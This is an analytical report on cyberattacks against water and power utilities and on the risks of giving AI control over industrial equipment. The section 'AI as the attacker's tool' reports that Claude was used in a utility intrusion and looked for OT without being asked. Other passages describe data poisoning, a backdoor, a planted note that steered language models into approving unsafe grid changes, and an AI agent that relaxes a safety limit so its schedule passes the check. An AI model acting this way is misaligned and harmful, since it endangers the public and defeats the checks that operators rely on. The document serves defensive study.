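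In December, Dragos reported that two waves of attacks in July had together reached thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. The second wave had gone largely unnoticed because the attackers changed machine settings without locking anyone out. Dragos learned of it only after a self-described hacktivist group released material online in November. Pearson told NPR that the attackers had tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits "with little understanding of the processes behind them". Their ignorance probably limited the damage, but it also makes the results less predictable.

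### What is attributed and what is suspected

These attacks may all be part of one Iranian campaign, but the evidence for Iranian involvement varies.

| Attacks | Actor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unitronics PLCs, from November 2023 | CyberAv3ngers, affiliated with the IRGC | Official US attribution |
| PLCs in water, energy and local government, from at least March 2026 | An Iranian-affiliated group | Official US attribution; Unit 42 identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers |
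| Water systems in Minnesota and other states, late July 2026 | Possibly Iran | Suspicion among experts and some intelligence officials; no official attribution |
| Second July wave, in more than two dozen countries | STRUVITE, Dragos' name for an unidentified group | Dragos sees technical overlap with CyberAv3ngers but no clear link, and names no state |

The argument about controllers does not depend on who was responsible for the late July attacks. It would be a little stronger if a government ordered them, because that would mean an attacker able to try something subtler still chose exposed PLCs.

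### False values on the operator display

An operator display has no sensor of its own. It reads values, such as the level in a tank, from the PLC and shows them on the screen. Anyone who can change the PLC's program or the display's configuration can therefore make the screen show a normal level while the tank drains. The operator then has no reason to intervene, and customers may notice the problem first.

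An AI system that takes its data from the same PLC would be misled too. The PLC may still have the true level from its sensor, but the operator, the historian and every model that depends on them receive the false one. An anomaly detector would not flag a steady, plausible level. A closed-loop pump scheduler might delay refilling an almost empty tank. If an operator asked a language model about the tank, it would repeat the false figure and perhaps make it more convincing.

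The attacker does not need to understand these models or even know that the utility has any. AA26-097A does not specify where the false values entered, and the entry point affects how far the error would spread. If the intruders altered only the display, the historian would still hold true readings, and a model that read them could reveal the discrepancy. If they altered the values inside the PLC, only data that bypasses the PLC could reveal it, such as readings from a flow meter that reports through a different device.

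### Disabled shutdowns and alarms

The other finding is that intruders have overridden the rules that keep equipment within safe limits. A PLC that runs a booster pump, for example, might have a rule to stop the pump and sound an alarm if the pressure gets too high. Such a rule is called an interlock, and it blocks an unsafe action whatever command the control software sends. At one US victim, the FBI found that intruders had loaded a project file that kept the instructions for running downstream equipment but overrode those that maintained safe conditions. The agencies also found changes that disabled critical shutdowns and alarms, so a process could become unsafe without any warning to staff.

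A plant altered in this way would seem to work normally. The pump would start and stop on schedule until the pressure rose and it failed to shut down. That could burst a main or endanger a worker nearby who was relying on the automatic shutdown. The agencies report no injuries from the campaign.

AI could miss this change as well. An assistant that summarises alarms would not report it if the PLC never raised an alarm. A maintenance model that treats automatic shutdowns as a sign of trouble might rate the machine as more reliable because the shutdowns have stopped. If the utility later retrained a model on records from those weeks, the model would learn to treat the altered behaviour as normal, which would be data poisoning even if the attacker never intended it.

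A model that reads the pressure itself is more likely to detect a problem, because disabling an alarm does not falsify the measurement. It could warn that the pressure was unusually high even though the PLC had raised no alarm. But intruders in the same campaign also falsified displayed data, and an attacker who disabled the alarm and falsified the readings inside the PLC could keep the model from detecting the high pressure.

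In closed-loop use, engineers can tolerate an occasional bad pumping plan from the model because the PLC will stop the pump when the tank is full. If an attacker disables that rule, an ordinary forecasting error could make the tank overflow, even if the model has not been corrupted.

### The attack on Polish wind, solar and heat plants

Electricity companies have the same weaknesses. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, described the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026).

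At the wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require multi-factor authentication. Inside, they found controllers with default passwords and damaged them so badly that many could not restart. Grid operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

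The report also describes attacks on computers running operator displays. The attackers got into those that still had the default administrator password and destroyed data. They tried and failed to break the password where someone had changed it, and left those machines undamaged. The number of machines was small, but the comparison is close to a natural experiment and gives fairly direct evidence that basic precautions decide many of these attacks.

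At the large heat plant, the attackers had obtained privileged accounts and tried to spread data-destroying software across the network, but the plant's security software detected and blocked it. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That figure matches the number of customers the plant supplies with heat, so the danger was probably a loss of heating rather than a blackout.

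The attackers did stop equipment at a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. This became public only in August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had started at a wind farm and moved into a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network was configured to let any connected device contact any other. One was a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's OT.

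After about a week of exploring, the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked them with new passwords. A steam turbine shut down, as did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still connected, and restored the PLCs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake.

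Attribution is uneven here too. The Record reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant, although that attack came through one of the wind farms.

### AI as the attacker's tool

AI played a part in some recent intrusions, but as a tool for the attackers. In January 2026 an unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into the office IT of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified a server linking OT data to the office network without being asked to look for OT. Claude then researched likely passwords and ran automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the utility's OT.

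Dragos concluded that the models made the intruder faster but added no new techniques for attacking OT. The intruder showed little knowledge of industrial systems, yet the models identified the link within hours of gaining access to the office network. Dragos was assessing models from the start of 2026, and newer ones are more capable.

In August the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and three other US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against exposed controllers. The agencies judged the activity to be mainly reconnaissance and preparation. They said AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They also said that tampering with interlocks could harm staff.

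For now, AI strengthens the case that controllers are the weaker point, because it makes them even easier to attack. But it could also make attacks on models more practical. Chen, Tan and Zhang needed only a laptop to compute their false temperatures, so the main obstacle to repeating their attack is expertise, which AI can increasingly supply.

### How far past incidents can settle the question

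Past incidents show which targets were easiest to attack in systems that contained little AI. A city the size of Braham may well have had no model to attack, and surveys suggest that few water utilities use AI at scale. The lack of attacks on models in these cases is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would do at a utility that relied on AI.

Investigators are also more likely to discover some attacks than others. When an intruder changes a password, the operator finds out at the next login. A corrupted forecast looks like an ordinary forecasting error, and staff may blame the weather. Even attacks on ordinary controllers can go unnoticed, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant and in the second July wave. If someone has already tampered with a utility's model, there may be no record of it.

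An attack on a town's PLC affects only that town, and even the 30 Polish wind and solar farms that were attacked were too small to disrupt the national grid. Because a grid operator's demand forecast affects a whole region, an attacker who wanted to cause a regional shortage might find it worth the extra effort to target. So far, the evidence that this could work comes from simulations.

The distinction between attacking a controller and attacking a model may also become less clear as utilities install more AI, because models need data from OT and each new data link is a possible way in. The Monterrey server and the Polish mobile network both existed to move data between systems, and attackers tried to reach equipment through both. Neither was necessarily set up for AI, but many AI projects need similar links.

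A utility can limit this danger with a one-way gateway, a device that lets readings leave OT but nothing back in. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend such gateways for historian data where appropriate. They suit advisory use, but closed-loop use needs a path back to the equipment, and an attacker who controls that path could send commands without having to fool the model.

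## The case that AI makes utilities safer

Connecting AI to OT gives attackers more ways in, but many grid operators, utilities and detection researchers think running without AI is also dangerous. They argue that power grids have become too complex for people to manage well unaided, and that software can catch faults and attacks that staff miss. At the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, staff did not at first recognise the attack.

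The measured benefits of AI so far are mostly in finding leaks. Software that looks for attacks has done well in simulations and on small test plants, but there is little evidence from working utilities. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

### Why operators want the help

ERCOT has to balance the output of about 1,250 generating units with the demand of more than 27 million customers. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and ERCOT argues that traditional forecasts, which rely on historical data and linear models, often can't adapt quickly enough. It also has to limit the scope of its real-time security studies because the calculations take too long. Faster machine-learning models might allow broader studies.

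The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, made a similar argument in a 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, NERC wrote that operators now need "increasing levels of cognition, attention, vigilance, knowledge, and abstract reasoning". A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also cited data overload and the growing mental load on operators.

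Complexity is a good reason to want better tools, but it doesn't show that AI tools work. NERC saw little use in debating whether control rooms should adopt AI, because its survey and interviews had found that some already had. It expected AI to free operators' attention only if extra tasks and distractions did not take up the time saved. PJM (2024), another large US grid operator, concluded from its own trials that AI has enormous potential, but that this potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

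### Measured gains and expected gains

ERCOT has published error figures for its two machine-learning forecasts over a typical week. The forecast of total battery charge was off by 6.23% on average. The forecast for large flexible customers was off by 6.62%, or 185 MW, but its error rose to 16%, or about 450 MW, in the early evening. An error of 450 MW is small for a grid whose demand can pass 70,000 MW, but it comes as solar power fades. ERCOT gives no error for an older method over the same week, so these figures don't show whether AI improved the forecasts.

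ERCOT retrains these models every day on the previous ten days of data. Poisoned records would therefore drop out of the training data after ten days, but they could also reach the models within a day.

The other benefits ERCOT describes are mostly expectations. It reports that early results show its tool for finding faulty market data is faster, but it doesn't say by how much. It also lists more than a dozen possible uses for AI, from predicting power station failures to tracing oscillations on the grid, and says nearly all of them would reduce risk and improve reliability. ERCOT calls these assessments preliminary.

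In *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide set from Texas RE (NERC's regional body for Texas), Dziho (2026) compared four basic models for forecasting ERCOT's hourly demand, using data from 2023 and 2024. The reported error averaged 480 MW, well under 1% of peak demand, without any weather data. This was a teaching example and is not used to run the grid. Leaving out weather data removes the input that Chen, Tan and Zhang attacked, but such a forecast could also miss the start of a heatwave.

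Dziho also describes AI replacing dangerous work at the Baltimore utility BGE, which inspects transmission lines with drones and image-recognition models. Dziho calls this safer, faster and cheaper. The safety claim is plausible because drones can spare workers from climbing towers, but Dziho gives no count of climbs avoided or injuries prevented.

Water utilities have reported more results. San Jose Water in California has put 13,600 acoustic sensors on fire hydrants since 2018. Machine-learning software picks out sounds that may be leaks, and an analyst reviews them before a crew goes out. Trenchless Technology's *San Jose Water Tauts Leak Detection Program* reports that the system has found more than 2,000 leaks. In the most recent year, it found 483 and saved more than 400 million gallons of water.

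A manager at the sensor manufacturer co-wrote that article with the utility's director of asset management, so both had reasons to present the system favorably. The leak count is probably accurate because crews can dig and check. The water saved is harder to measure because it depends on how long each leak would otherwise have run. The article also says the false alarm rate is low but doesn't give a figure.

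Two smaller trials had similar results. Missoula Water in Montana found more than 12 unknown leaks with 30 acoustic devices, and every alert checked in the field was a real leak, according to WaterWorld's *Missoula launches data-driven leak detection effort to curb decades of water loss*. Technicians screen the alerts first, which probably raises that share. In England, a Northumbrian Water manager said a trial of leak loggers had found a large leak that normal methods had missed (Envirotech Online's *English water utility firm's leakage trial achieves nightline target*). It isn't clear how much of either result came from machine learning and how much from sensors that listen all the time.

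Finding leaks early should make the public safer, because a small leak can become a burst main and cause a loss of pressure. However, these utilities measured only leaks and water, so the effect on bursts or illness is an inference.

### How an anomaly detector works

An anomaly detector for a water network uses a model trained on records of normal operation, ideally with no attacks in them. The model learns how tank levels, flows and pump states change together, then predicts the next sensor reading. The detector raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold.

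For a tank, the model has to learn something close to this equation:

predicted level = current level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 500 square metres. A pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws 40. The level should rise by 60 ÷ 500 = 0.12 metres, or 12 cm, in an hour. If the sensor shows a fall of 10 cm, the error is 22 cm. An engineer who has seen normal errors stay below 5 cm might set the threshold there, so an error of 22 cm would trigger an alarm.

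The new level might look normal on its own, but it is suspicious because the pump was running and the level should have risen. The main advantage of a detector that compares many readings is that it can catch this mismatch, which a simple high or low limit would miss. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, because a leak, a broken sensor or an attack could each produce the same 22 cm error. An attacker who falsifies all the related readings consistently may produce no error at all.

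A lower alarm threshold catches smaller changes but also raises more alarms about harmless ones, such as a rise in water use when people fill pools on a hot day.

### The BATADAL contest

The best-known comparison of these detectors for water networks is BATADAL, a 2017 contest described in *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018). Seven teams received simulated SCADA data from C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized network with seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. The data covered 43 quantities, recorded hourly. One set held a year of normal operation and another contained seven attacks, only some of which the organisers labelled. The teams then had to find seven new attacks in unlabelled data.

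In one of the training attacks, the attacker sent a pump's PLC a false tank level of 0.5 metres. The PLC kept two pumps running for 60 hours, and the tank overflowed. Meanwhile the attacker altered the level sent to SCADA to hide the rise. In other attacks, the attacker replaced live readings with a recording from a day or two earlier.

The score gave equal weight to speed and accuracy:

score = ½ × speed + ½ × accuracy

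The speed score was 1 minus the average detection delay, with each delay measured as a fraction of the attack's length. The accuracy score was the average of the share of attack hours that the detector flagged and the share of safe hours that it did not flag. The test data had 407 attack hours and 1,682 safe hours.

| Main method | Attacks found | Attack hours flagged | Safe hours wrongly flagged | Score |
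|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation | 7 | 95% | 5 | 0.970 |
| Outlier tests, a neural network and statistical patterns | 7 | 92% | 69 | 0.949 |
| Statistical patterns across all sensors | 7 | 84% | 5 | 0.927 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 6 | 89% | 45 | 0.894 |
| Rule checks, then a neural network | 7 | 86% | 541 | 0.802 |
| Control rules, data patterns and hydraulic relationships | 7 | 33% | 14 | 0.773 |
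| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 3 | 40% | 195 | 0.534 |

These scores overstate how well the systems performed. An alarm that never stopped would have scored 0.75, because it would have detected every attack at once and lost marks only for the safe hours. Taormina and colleagues accepted this bias because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The fifth-place system scored only 0.05 higher than a permanent alarm and wrongly flagged almost a third of the safe hours. The speed score also allowed longer delays for longer attacks, so finding a ten-hour attack after five hours earned the same credit as finding a two-hour attack after one.

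The winning team relied mainly on conventional hydraulic simulation, which somewhat weakens the claim that utilities need AI for this job. The organisers had also given every team the network model that generated the data, an advantage few real utilities would have, and water demand in the simulation was unusually regular. Taormina and colleagues expected the method to have more trouble with a real network, where nobody knows the exact condition of every pipe and pump.

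### The SWaT testbed

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built a small, six-stage physical treatment plant called SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) to test attack detectors on real pumps and sensors. Its widely used dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators, according to *SRLR* (2025).

Early detectors missed many of the attacks. *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) compares three of them attack by attack. Of the first 17 attacks, its own neural network completely missed seven, an older neural network missed ten, and a simpler statistical classifier missed seven. The classifier also flagged less than 4% of each of two others.

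The 2018 network took between 3 and 297 seconds to detect the attacks it caught. The slowest case appears to be an attack that both older detectors missed. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes it as lowering a reported tank level by 1 mm each second. After 297 seconds, the reported level would have been about 30 cm too low, which might be harmless in a large tank but not in a small one.

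The alarms also didn't always point staff to the part of the plant under attack. When one attack targeted a valve and a level sensor in the first stage, the 2018 network first flagged devices in the fourth and fifth stages.

Researchers report better results on SWaT with newer detectors. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that models which parts of the plant affect which others, instead of only learning which readings tend to move together. The paper reports 74% fewer false alarms across SWaT and two other datasets, and the detector identified the root cause 78.4% of the time.

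### From test data to working utilities

Most research on these detectors still uses data of this kind. *Cybersecurity in Water Distribution Networks* (Habib, Jurcut and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI detection published from 2014 to 2025. Ten were themselves reviews. Eight used BATADAL data, and four used SCADA testbeds such as SWaT. Habib and colleagues put these two groups together at nearly 54% of the studies. Only three studies used SCADA data from a real utility.

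Detectors in the reviewed studies often reach 95% to 99% accuracy, but researchers usually train and test them on the same network. Habib and colleagues found that researchers rarely check whether a detector works on a network it wasn't trained on. Researchers also rarely report how many alarms staff would have to handle or how long detection takes. None of the studies tested how operators respond to the alarms.

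The few studies that used real data are less favorable. In one that used data from a German utility, every method tested was vulnerable to some kinds of noise or attack, and problems with the data often mattered more than the choice of method. Anomaly detection worked reasonably well in a study at a Dutch utility, but the records contained too few kinds of anomaly for a thorough test.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors against the same kinds of attack on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Each detector was allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the traditional statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven attacks. On the real data, detection rates fell, some more than others, and neural networks did worst. A sodium facility is very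 different from a waterworks, but I expect detectors there would also catch fewer attacks on real data than in simulation.

In one simulation covered by the review, of a linked power grid and water network, a neural network detected manipulated readings and replaced them with its own estimates. This reduced the effect of stealthy attacks on water service by about 88%. However, a real utility that replaced readings automatically would be using AI in a closed loop, so a mistake by the detector could disturb the pumps.

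### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that checks one reading a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 526 false alarms a year, or roughly ten a week.

If the utility suffers one attack a year and the detector always catches it with a single alarm, only one alarm in 527, or about 0.2%, would be real. The detector would still be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of how useful it would be. About 12% of the readings in the SWaT test data come from attacks. That share would be tiny at a real utility, so a much larger proportion of the alarms would be false than in the test.

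The result changes a lot with the setup.

| Setup | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One check a minute, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 526 | 1 in 527 |
| One check a minute, 0.01% rate | 53 | 1 in 54 |
| One check an hour, 0.1% rate | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 43 separate checks a minute, 0.1% rate each | About 22,600 | About 1 in 22,600 |

Hourly checks would be much easier on staff, but an attack could run for almost an hour before the next one. The last row shows the effect of setting a separate alarm for each of the 43 quantities in the BATADAL data, which is a good reason to combine the alarms into one.

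The contest produced similar numbers. The winner wrongly flagged five of 1,682 safe hours, or about 26 hours a year at that rate. The runner-up scored only 0.021 lower, but its rate would mean about 359 wrongly flagged hours a year.

The figure of 526 false alarms a year probably overstates the work for staff, because false alarms tend to come in runs. A stuck sensor might set off an alarm every minute until someone fixes it. If the average run lasted ten minutes and the software grouped each run into one alert, staff would see about 53 alerts a year, or about one a week.

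A large control room could handle ten alarms a week, but Braham's two-person public works department would find it harder. At 20 minutes each, checking 526 alarms would take about 175 hours a year, or more than four working weeks, to find one attack. People who check hundreds of false alarms may also stop checking carefully. San Jose Water pays for an analyst to review suspicious sounds so that it doesn't have to send a crew after every one, but a small utility may not be able to afford this.

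The case for detectors is stronger if they look for faults as well as attacks. Suppose the same detector also catches 50 faults a year, such as leaks, failing pumps and broken sensors. About one alarm in 11 would then lead staff to a real problem, and the utility would benefit even in a year without an attack. This fits the measured results from water utilities, which come from finding leaks. However, staff who are used to finding broken sensors may mistake an attack for another broken sensor.

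## The case for letting AI advise but not make safety decisions

A utility can use AI to find leaks, flag odd readings and forecast demand without letting it operate any equipment. In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended something close to this in joint security principles. The agencies accept that AI can make utilities more efficient and help staff make decisions. They are most wary of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can then grow before operators know about it.

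The advice is voluntary and limits closed-loop use without banning it. In its summary of the key measures, the NSA (2025) told utilities to keep a person involved in critical decisions and to add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

### The four principles

1. **Understand AI.** Utilities should learn how models fail, settle who is responsible for each part of the system, and train staff to question its output.
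2. **Consider whether AI suits the job.** An established tool may do the job with less risk. If a utility does choose AI, it should protect the data and find out what AI its vendors have built into their products.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** Senior managers, engineers and security staff should all take part in overseeing the system, and should keep testing it after it goes into service.
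4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Staff should be able to see what the AI is doing, and essential equipment should keep working safely if the AI fails.

One reason is that models drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from those in their training data. A model that sets chemical doses for river water might do well until the plant starts drawing from a reservoir. Nothing has broken, so no device reports a fault. Staff may also struggle to find the cause, because a neural network contains no written rule that an engineer could read and correct. If the model only advises, staff have a chance to reject a strange dose, but under closed-loop control the wrong dose may already be in the water when they start looking for the cause.

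The agencies are strictest about language models, which can produce plausible but false statements. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean physical safety, such as whether a process could injure someone or damage property. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. This is a problem for safety functions, which engineers normally test by confirming that they respond the same way every time.

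Language models have improved greatly since then, but newer evidence still supports the judgement. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, had Claude models propose changes on a simulated local grid. The models often checked the grid data against separate customer meters unprompted. Even so, a planted note or an error in the grid records led them to approve unsafe changes. A separate check that the models could not bypass blocked nearly all of these changes.

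The agencies' position on smaller models is less clear. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, yet their table of uses includes small machine-learning models inside controllers that help keep equipment in a safe state. A utility could cite the document for or against using such a controller.

### The recommended practices and the failures they address

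The agencies prefer designs in which OT sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Where data has to reach the business network, it should pass through a one-way link and a holding area that staff can audit. An attacker who breaks into the AI system, or the vendor's cloud service that hosts it, then has no ready-made route to the pumps. This design doesn't protect the AI's advice, because the AI still receives any false readings.

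Staff should check the AI's advice against other sensors to catch bad advice. CISA suggests vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and even human senses. If a model rates a pump as healthy but the casing is unusually hot, the crew has a reason to stop the pump.

The second source has to be independent of the data the AI used. Xia tested this with 1,654 requests to let solar systems export more power, all of which would bring the voltage close to its limit or just over it. When an attacker falsified the solar data, a physics-based check that relied on the same data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A check that also used readings from independent customer meters approved 3.1%. It also rejected 22% of the safe requests, although these were all within 1% of the limit. An attack tailored to the stronger check got 20% of the unsafe requests approved, so independent readings reduce the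 risk a lot but don't remove it.

Safe operating bounds limit how far a wrong output can push the equipment. A utility might let a model choose a chlorine dose between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre and block anything outside that range. This would stop a dose of 10, but not a dose of 1 on a day when the water needs 3. Bounds also depend on interlocks or other protections that an attacker can't easily change.

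The agencies expect that as utilities gain experience, they will add anomaly detectors that can find subtler faults than fixed limits can. The agencies advise comparing a detector's false alarms with the number of real problems, because almost every alarm can be false when attacks are rare.

If a model's performance falls below a set level, the system should return to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a pump scheduler might go back to the PLC's old level limits after its demand forecast has been off by more than 10% for several hours. This fallback handles drift and models that stop working, but it would not catch a backdoor like GridTroj until after the trigger appeared.

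Conventional automation is probably an easier fallback than manual operation, which many utilities would struggle to keep up for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (cited in The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026).

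Utilities should also log the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines. If the AI shares an engineer's account, investigators can't easily tell which of them changed a setting. Separate logs don't prevent harm, but they can shorten an investigation. At the smaller Polish heat plant, an AI with access to the controls would have been one more possible cause to rule out.

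Testing should start in simple simulations, where engineers can make changes quickly, and then move to realistic equipment that is separate from the live plant. The later tests can include hardware in the loop, such as a real PLC that controls a simulated process. The AI should go into the live plant for further testing only after these stages. A model that works in simulation may respond too slowly over a real control network or misread data from an old device, and hardware tests can reveal these problems without putting anyone at risk. Testers will learn little about attacks unless they try some, so the agencies also recommend regular exercises in which specialists attack the AI.

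The agencies also want owners to control AI built into equipment. Contracts should require vendors to disclose AI features, warn customers if a model turns out to give improper advice, and set out when the owner can switch the features off. Without these terms, a utility might not know that a controller contains a learned model or needs an internet connection to work.

Switching off the model may not be enough, as the title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* indicates. If a scheduler has already sent 24 hours of pump commands, the pumps may keep following them after the model stops.

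### The generator-maintenance case

The agencies illustrate the second principle with their fictional generator example. The organisation wants fewer costly breakdowns, and 30 days' warning of a failure would give its maintenance team time to order parts and plan the work.

| Part of the assessment | What the organisation sets |
|---|---|
| Data needed | Past sensor readings and maintenance records, processed in near-real time |
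| Security | Protection for stored and moving data, with a log of any access or change |
| Network load | No more than 80% of bandwidth |
| Alarms | False alarms are rare, and alarms give enough context to act on |
| Downtime | 25% lower |
| Maintenance costs | 15% lower |
| Overall equipment effectiveness (a combined measure of running time, speed and quality) | 10% higher |
| Risk if the AI is wrong | Premature replacement of equipment |

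The stated risk covers only a false alarm, in which the model flags a healthy part as faulty and the organisation wastes money. It leaves out the more dangerous error, a missed failure, in which the model classifies a generator as healthy when it is about to break down.

A model could meet the targets and still miss most failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a utility has ten generator failures a year, each causing 100 hours of downtime, or 1,000 hours in total. The model predicts four, and each planned repair takes 30 hours. Downtime falls to 6 × 100 + 4 × 30 = 720 hours, a cut of 28%. If a planned repair costs half as much as an emergency one, maintenance costs fall by 20%. The project has beaten both targets even though the model missed six of the ten failures. If the utility has also cut routine inspections because it trusts the model, those six could be more dangerous than before.

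The omission is probably an oversight in a short example. Elsewhere in the document, CISA tells owners to know how many false negatives, or missed problems, to expect from an AI system. But a second example, which monitors a maintenance model by looking for statistical outliers in its predictions of downtime, has a similar gap. A missed failure would not show up as an outlier, because the model would predict ordinary downtime for a machine it wrongly rates as healthy. The utility would have to compare past predictions with actual breakdowns and set a limit on the share of failures the model may miss.

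### Decisions too fast for human approval

Supporters of closed-loop control argue that waiting for a person can itself be dangerous. The blackout of 28 April 2025, when more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, is a good example. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a failure that began with rising voltage. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils. Spanish operators switched these by hand. At 12:32 p.m. about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest.

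At 12:32:57 power plants began to disconnect because of the high voltage, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. Within 21 seconds, about 2,000 MW of generation had disconnected. An AI adviser that gave the operators a perfect recommendation at the start would probably have made no difference.

The agencies' best reply is that the grid needed automation, which doesn't have to mean AI. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. A fixed rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit could do this, and engineers could test it thoroughly beforehand. *Assured autonomy* (2025) similarly argues that faster control calls for predictable decisions that engineers can certify. There is more reason to insist on predictable behaviour when nobody has time to step in.

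Supporters of AI can answer that fixed rules protect only against events their designers anticipated. Both countries' automatic load shedding worked as designed during the blackout but failed to stop it, because engineers had built it mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency. A learned controller might cope with a wider range of events. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) reports that one stabilised a simplified model of the UK grid after the loss of a single line, by adjusting how easily current flowed through other lines. But the controller has not been fully validated with real dispatch systems. A model trained on past events might also have done badly in Spain, because the blackout was the first of its kind in Europe.

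Even some advocates of giving AI much more responsibility would keep it out of the fastest decisions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose AI agents that would take over much of the work of grid dispatchers, but not the protection that acts within milliseconds or seconds. For slower decisions, the person's role would depend on how much time is available.

| Time scale | Example | Person's role |
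|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Protection devices and the first response to a change in frequency | None, but conventional automation acts instead of AI |
| Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery scheduling | Sets limits and takes over if the AI goes outside them |
| Minutes to hours | Revising generator schedules during the day | Checks the work at certain stages |
| Hours to days | Next-day plans, planned outages | Approves every plan |

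The strongest objection to a strict advisory rule concerns how often schedules change. If a grid revises its schedule every 15 minutes, a dispatcher has to understand each plan and act on it before the next one arrives. Renewable power makes such revisions more frequent, and the number of trained dispatchers can't grow at the same rate. Dispatchers may therefore review plans more carefully if they have to approve only a few important stages instead of everything.

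The same paper also gives a good reason for caution. Suppose an AI agent has to find a schedule that keeps every line within its limit, and no such schedule exists. The agent might relax one of the limits to get an answer. If the safety check then uses the relaxed limit, the unsafe schedule passes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose an outside check on both the agent's formulation of the problem and its answer. They also want regular drills in which the utility withdraws the AI to see whether staff can take over in time. So far, the few prototypes of such agents have acted only on simulators.

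Another design lets the AI act but puts a conventional check between it and the equipment. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a physics simulation tested each action a learned controller proposed. It rejected about 1% of them, and a conventional controller took over when it did. The check covered dips in frequency and overheating, but did not certify the grid against voltage collapse or slow power swings between regions, so the low rejection rate is reassuring only about frequency dips and overheating. Spain had regional power swings shortly before its blackout, and then a voltage failure, though its voltage rose instead of collapsing.

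Grid operators mostly describe an approach closer to the agencies' position. ERCOT stresses the need for speed in real-time operations, but presents machine learning as decision support for its staff. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a similar division of work in research on AI agents, in which trusted engineering software does the calculations. GAIA, a dispatch assistant covered in the paper, leaves final decisions to human dispatchers.

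### Chemical dosing in South Korea

Some water utilities already let AI act without approval. K-water, South Korea's public water company, says in *AI Water Treatment Plant* that it has a plant that operates autonomously, following a pilot at Hwaseong that ended in April 2022. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government described human involvement in setting chemical doses at Hwaseong as minimal, and noted a plan to extend the system to 43 plants by 2024. The city of Daejeon scheduled full operation of an automatic system for May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The system adds coagulant, which makes dirt clump together so that the plant can remove it. These utilities seem to give AI much more control than the American utilities in the surveys do.

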